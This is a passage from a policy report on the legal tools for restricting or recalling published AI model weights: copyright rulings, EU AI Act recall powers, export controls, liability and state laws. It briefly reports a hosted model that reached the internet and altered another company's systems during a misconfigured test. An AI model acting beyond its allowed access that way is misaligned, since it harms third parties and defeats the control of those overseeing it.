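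Once copies of a model's weights have spread, copyright has one advantage over an FTC order, which is that it applies to everyone. If a file of weights contains an unlawful copy of a song, anyone who copies the file may be infringing, even if no court has named them. Whether weights can contain such copies therefore matters much more for published models than for hosted ones.

### Whether weights contain copies of works

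On 11 November 2025, Munich Regional Court I largely upheld claims against two OpenAI companies by GEMA, a society that collects royalties for German composers and lyricists. GEMA won an injunction, disclosure of information and damages, according to PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025). The court held that song lyrics memorised in a model can count as a reproduction under copyright law, according to RAUE (2026), the law firm that represents GEMA. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) noted that OpenAI's appeal was pending in August 2026.

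The same chamber decided a second case, against the music generator Suno, on 31 July 2026. GEMA's staff and lawyers had given Suno the original lyrics, title and general style of six songs, including "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool", without describing the music. Suno produced recordings with tunes recognisably similar to the originals. Munich Regional Court I (2026) reasoned that lyrics leave a composer free to choose almost any melody, so neither the prompts nor chance could explain the resemblance. Suno had trained its model on the songs, and the court concluded that the model had memorised them.

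The judges then found that a memorised song is a copy in law, because the song was physically present in the model's parameters, on servers, and people could hear it with ordinary equipment. It made no difference that no single parameter contained the song. The court compared the model to an image file with its information scattered throughout, and pointed out that a compressed MP3 is a copy too. Suno argued that its model was far too small to store its training data, but the court answered that GEMA had complained about only six songs.

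Suno also could not rely on the European exception for text and data mining, which permits copying for automated analysis. The court held that the exception covers copies made to prepare the training data, but not copies that remain in the finished model. It added that Suno had obtained the songs unlawfully by getting around YouTube's protection against downloading.

The finding of memorisation is persuasive for these songs, but it doesn't establish how easily an ordinary user could get the model to reproduce them. GEMA entered the same prompt 176 times for one song and four times for another, and chose the clearest result for each. The court considered the repetition irrelevant because each attempt used the same parameters. That reasoning is sound on whether the model contains the song, but the number of attempts still matters to how much harm the copy does.

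In London, the High Court reached a different result on 4 November 2025 in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. This case is the closest to this report's subject because Stable Diffusion's weights were already public. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" of its photographs, and that Stability had imported the model into the country by offering it for download. Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an infringing copy can be intangible, but held that a model that "does not store or reproduce" the works is not one. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

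The rulings conflict less than they appear to. The Munich judges found that Suno's model had memorised particular songs, while Getty did not try to prove that Stable Diffusion had memorised the photographs in dispute. A British court might treat a model differently if a claimant showed that the model could reproduce a picture almost exactly.

The EU's highest court may settle the European side of the question, but perhaps not in its first case on generative AI. In that case, the Hungarian publisher Like Company is suing Google over news articles. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the court on 3 November that the questions about training were hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. He discussed them anyway, but said some of his views on them were provisional. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) reports that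 he considers training generally lawful under the data-mining exception if the developer had lawful access to the works. TechnoLlama's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright* warns that his reasoning would still let courts treat statistical patterns in weights as copies of the training data. The court often follows such opinions but is not bound by them.

### What these rulings would mean for a downloadable model

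The Munich court forbade Suno to store the songs in its model's parameters on German territory or to let the model play them to the public there. Each violation carries a fine of up to €250,000. Suno also has to disclose its use of the songs and pay damages. The judgment is not final, but GEMA can already enforce the main prohibitions if it deposits security of €150,000 for each. The court did not order Suno to destroy anything, and Suno can comply by buying a licence, retraining the model, or removing it from the German servers that deliver it to users.

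If Suno had published the weights, it could still have removed its own German copies, but not the copies its users had downloaded. Under the court's reasoning, each of those users would have a copy of the songs on their disk. GEMA could ask a hosting site to take the file down, and sue a German company that kept using it. German copyright law also lets rights holders demand that an infringer destroy unlawful copies in its possession and recall copies from distribution, unless this would be disproportionate.

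It is less clear that the uploader would be liable for making the songs available to the public. In Suno's case the court rejected such a claim because, as SKW Schwarz explains, it was not satisfied that users could get a song whenever they chose if it might take 176 attempts. Munich Regional Court I also observed that a copy can exist in a model even if only someone with full access to the parameters could perceive it, but that such a work might not be publicly accessible. Publishing weights could therefore give people unlawful copies without making the songs available to them in the legal sense.

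If Getty wins its appeal, the effect in Britain would depend on who has the file. The law on infringing copies applies only to people who know or have reason to believe the copies infringe, and who either import them for something other than private and domestic use or possess or distribute them in business. A company that ran the model after a well-publicised judgment would be at risk, but a hobbyist who downloaded it at home mostly would not.

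Copyright can therefore help to clear a model from hosting sites and company servers. But regulators can't rely on it to remove the model that most needs withdrawing, because whether a model infringes copyright has little to do with how dangerous it is. Copyright might apply to an otherwise harmless model that has memorised "Daddy Cool" but not to one that can attack a power grid, which might contain no protected work. Even when copyright does apply, the rights holder can settle for a licence fee, and the model then stays public.

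### Recall under the EU AI Act

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act explicitly lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's duties for such models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

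The Act defines recall only for AI systems, not for the models inside them. A recall is a measure "aiming to achieve" a system's return to the provider, its removal from service or the disabling of its use. A developer that took down its own page and asked every host it knew of to remove the model might satisfy that definition even if thousands of copies stayed in use. The Commission could make the developer do more, but a fine would not enable it to recover copies outside its control.

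Publishing weights can reduce a developer's duties under the EU AI Act. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with public weights and basic information about its design and use, don't have to prepare the documentation that other providers must prepare for regulators and for companies building on the model. They still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft, whether or not they plan to publish the weights.

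Developers must notify the Commission when a model reaches the Act's systemic-risk threshold. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says this is especially important for models they plan to release as open source, because the rules may be harder to enforce after release. But the notice does not start a waiting period, so a developer can notify the Commission and publish before anyone there has looked at the model.

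The voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025, which helps developers comply with the Act, addresses the problem more directly. Özcan and colleagues note that it relies on safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to downstream users because monitoring a published model is difficult. Under the code, safeguards should withstand attempts to remove them, including by fine-tuning, and developers should take account of how they will release the model. If read strictly, this standard would be hard for open-weight models to meet, because researchers have not yet found safeguards that reliably withstand removal.

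The code's security rules are more favourable to publication. Developers have to protect a model's weights from theft only until they publish or delete them, which makes sense. But developers are also exempt if their model is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download. One developer's decision to publish can therefore reduce the security required of other developers, and withdrawing the published model can't restore the old standard.

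People who alter a model may become responsible for it themselves. However, the Commission's guidelines generally treat them as providers of a new general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so the rule doesn't cover most people who do it.

### Why export rules stop at published material

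US export rules generally do not apply to published technology. An export licence controls who abroad may receive a technology, so it achieves little once the technology is public. The exclusion also keeps the Commerce Department out of many disputes about free speech. But it applies even to the decision to publish, when the department could still limit who receives the technology.

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the January 2025 rule on model weights would have required a licence, with some exceptions, to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to any destination. Because the rule did not cover open weights, a developer might have needed permission to send its model to one foreign laboratory but not to post it for the whole world. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls,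 New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* adds that the rule exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. Each stronger open model would therefore have exempted more closed models.

The department could change this by requiring American developers to get a licence before publishing certain weights. Its rules already make a similar exception for certain computer files for making guns, which since 2020 have remained under control even when somebody has posted them online. An exception for weights would be harder to write, because a gun file makes a known object, while somebody has to test a model to find out what it can do. The licensing system would also need the free-speech protections discussed earlier. The White House opposed the idea in August 2025, when its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, suggested that the United States should not impose export controls on open-weight models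 (Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025)).

Controls on what a model needs to run are easier to justify. Khawam argues that export controls need to act at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate because they can't be downloaded. The Commerce Department already restricts their export to China, but many foreign companies can still rent chips over the internet, and the department's power over remote access is doubtful. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that Mayer Brown described as pending in June 2026, would give the department that power for anything subject to the export rules, including chips running a published model that is not itself covered.

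Such controls affect large models much more than ones that run on a home computer, and they also restrict honest users. A chip supplier or cloud company cannot easily tell a laboratory repairing software from one preparing to attack it, and cutting off a whole country denies the chips to both.

### Hosts, sanctions and people who keep copies

In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that governments can enforce a ban on a dangerous open model through hosting sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He expects that the model would survive underground but that ordinary businesses would avoid it, as they avoid stolen credit cards. He compares the ban to those on guns and on sexual images of children, which governments enforce even though criminals break them.

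Published model weights are more like abusive images than guns, because deleting a file leaves every other copy in place, whereas seizing a gun leaves one fewer in circulation. Laws against abusive images do make them harder to find and riskier to keep, by making everyone who has a copy liable to punishment. Neither an FTC order nor an EU recall does that. In February 2025 the British government introduced a bill to make it a crime to possess an AI tool designed to make sexual images of children, punishable by up to five years in prison.

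A possession offence suits a tool with no legitimate use, but it would be much harder to defend for a general-purpose model that a hospital and an extortionist might both have downloaded lawfully. A government banning such a model would have to give people time to replace it, and would probably need exceptions for researchers and defenders.

Sanctions have gaps as well. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what companies may send to a listed firm but not what people may download from it. The department can also prohibit technology from countries it considers adversaries, and in 2024 it used this power to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling or updating antivirus software in the United States. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, but a downloaded model would work as well after a ban as before. The Berman Amendment also stops the president from using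 emergency economic powers to block trade in "informational materials", though courts have not decided whether that includes model weights.

A developer can try to restrict users through its licence, but the model still works for someone who breaches it. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit prohibition. To sue for breach, the developer must discover the misuse and find a court with jurisdiction over the user. Licences work best against established companies, which have lawyers and something to lose.

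Governments can also target the harm rather than the model. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires online platforms to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including images made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request. This requirement applies regardless of which model produced the image. However, it helps only after someone has posted the image, and a similar request could not remove a virus from a hospital's computers.

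### Rules that apply before publication

A regulator has more options before the weights are published. It can require tests or a licence, impose a delay, or let the developer decide and hold it liable for harm.

Liability is the least intrusive of these options. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that it works well when the person taking the risk knows most about it, but poorly when that person could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Both weaknesses apply to published weights. A developer worth $1 billion has no more to lose from a $50 billion disaster than from a $1 billion one, and victims may never learn which model an attacker used. Even if they find out, the developer can blame whoever removed the safeguards.

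The EU's new rules on defective products show how liability can shrink when a developer gives up control. They treat software as a product and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is generally not liable for a defect that arose after the product went on the market, unless the defect comes from updates or anything else it still controls. A company that hosts a model can therefore be liable for later defects as long as it runs the service, while a company that publishes weights can argue that someone else made the dangerous change. Open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. To correct this, a law could require developers to buy insurance if they publish the weights of models above a certain level of capability, though insurers would have very little data for setting a price.

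Testing duties deal with harms that no developer could pay for, but they protect people only if failing a test has consequences. A licensing system lets the regulator refuse publication, but the regulator may be slow, political or wrong. A fixed delay is easier to administer because nobody has to judge the model, though it holds up harmless models as long as dangerous ones. The licensing system described earlier would limit the regulator's power by setting a 30-day deadline and having a judge rule on any refusal.

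No US law currently provides for such a system. The federal review set up after the June 2026 executive order is formally voluntary, but MacCarthy calls it "voluntary in name only" because companies that refuse face the threat of export controls. The review also apparently excludes open-weight models, which he attributes partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies.

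He gives the example of Meta, whose hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's internal systems during a security test that the testing company had misconfigured. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and doing so would apparently exempt that version from the review. The review therefore concentrates on the models for which a mistake is easiest to fix.

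A review of an open model should test what the model can do without its safeguards, as OpenAI did before publishing gpt-oss. Defenders of the exemption often argue that reviewing safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, but that is a reason to test more thoroughly. MacCarthy instead answers that fine-tuning can remove safeguards from closed models too. This reply is weak because the provider of a closed model can refuse to offer fine-tuning.

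State laws treat hosted and published models alike. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A smaller company doesn't need a plan, even if it publishes a very capable model. All developers covered by the law must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law doesn't impose a waiting period or let officials stop a release.

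New York's RAISE Act came closer to a rule about release. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the law closer to California's, though it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Both laws could face a federal challenge, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to contest state AI laws that conflict with his policy.

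An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. Opponents complained that nobody could do this with published weights, and the legislature limited the duty to copies under the developer's control. A developer could then have met the requirement by giving up control of its model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes requiring Chinese open models to pass the same mandatory safety tests as any other model before entering the US market, instead of banning them based on nationality. Unlike a purchasing restriction or an official warning, such a test would measure what the particular model can do. But a Chinese developer publishes for the whole world at once, so the test would prevent publication only if the developer cared enough about American customers to wait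 for the result.

| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Is it stricter because weights cannot be recalled? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The Act is in force, the code is voluntary | Slightly, by asking for early notice and durable safeguards |
| US federal review | Voluntary | No, it apparently exempts open weights |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No |
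| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No |
| Compulsory tests for all models, including Chinese ones | Proposal | No, the same tests would apply to hosted models |
| Chinese rules on AI services | In force since 2023 | No, and officials have not settled their policy on openness |

### China's own debate

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that the Chinese government has not decided how to balance openness with security, although outsiders often describe China as committed to open weights. President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries should encourage open source and openness, but Webster points out that he also called for "security and controllability". The government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. Since it let them publish DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, Webster infers that officials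 did not consider the risk of those models unacceptable.

Openness has served China well so far. It has put Chinese technology into products around the world, attracted investors and talent, and undercut expensive American models. Developers short of chips also benefit when customers run the models on their own hardware.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end this. People in China have to identify themselves to get online, the state monitors the platforms where they could reach a large audience, and developers train some political discipline into the models. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to change the policy. The export controls on hacking tools that China proposed in October fit that view.

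China's 2023 rules on generative AI services cover both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that the rules focus more on content, intellectual property and users' rights than on testing for unexpected abilities. China can therefore stop a dangerous release, but may not learn of the danger in time to do so.

### Rules that bind only those within reach

MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who objects that an American ban on published weights would stop legitimate companies and researchers while "bad actors abroad would simply download them". Peng is largely right about serious attackers once the weights are public, but hosting bans and cloud controls can still reduce casual misuse.

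The objection is weaker against a rule that applies before publication. Only a small number of companies can train a leading model, and most of them are in the United States or China. A government that wants to keep a model private has to reach one known developer before publication, rather than the millions of people who could download the model afterward.

A rule in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to publish. The release dates given earlier suggest that an American rule could protect people from a model like Mythos Preview for months, but from one like Amazon's Ergo for almost no time. American open developers could fairly complain that a rule covering models like Ergo put them at a disadvantage without protecting anyone. A regulator could address this by exempting models that add nothing dangerous to what is already public.

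The United States and China would both have to act to hold back a model for longer. MacCarthy thinks they could cooperate on narrow technical dangers, as their police forces already do against child abuse networks and online fraud. He argues that the United States would have more to bargain with if every model had to pass American safety tests before entering its market. The United States has exempted open models from its own review, so it has given up that leverage and has little standing to ask China for a stricter rule.
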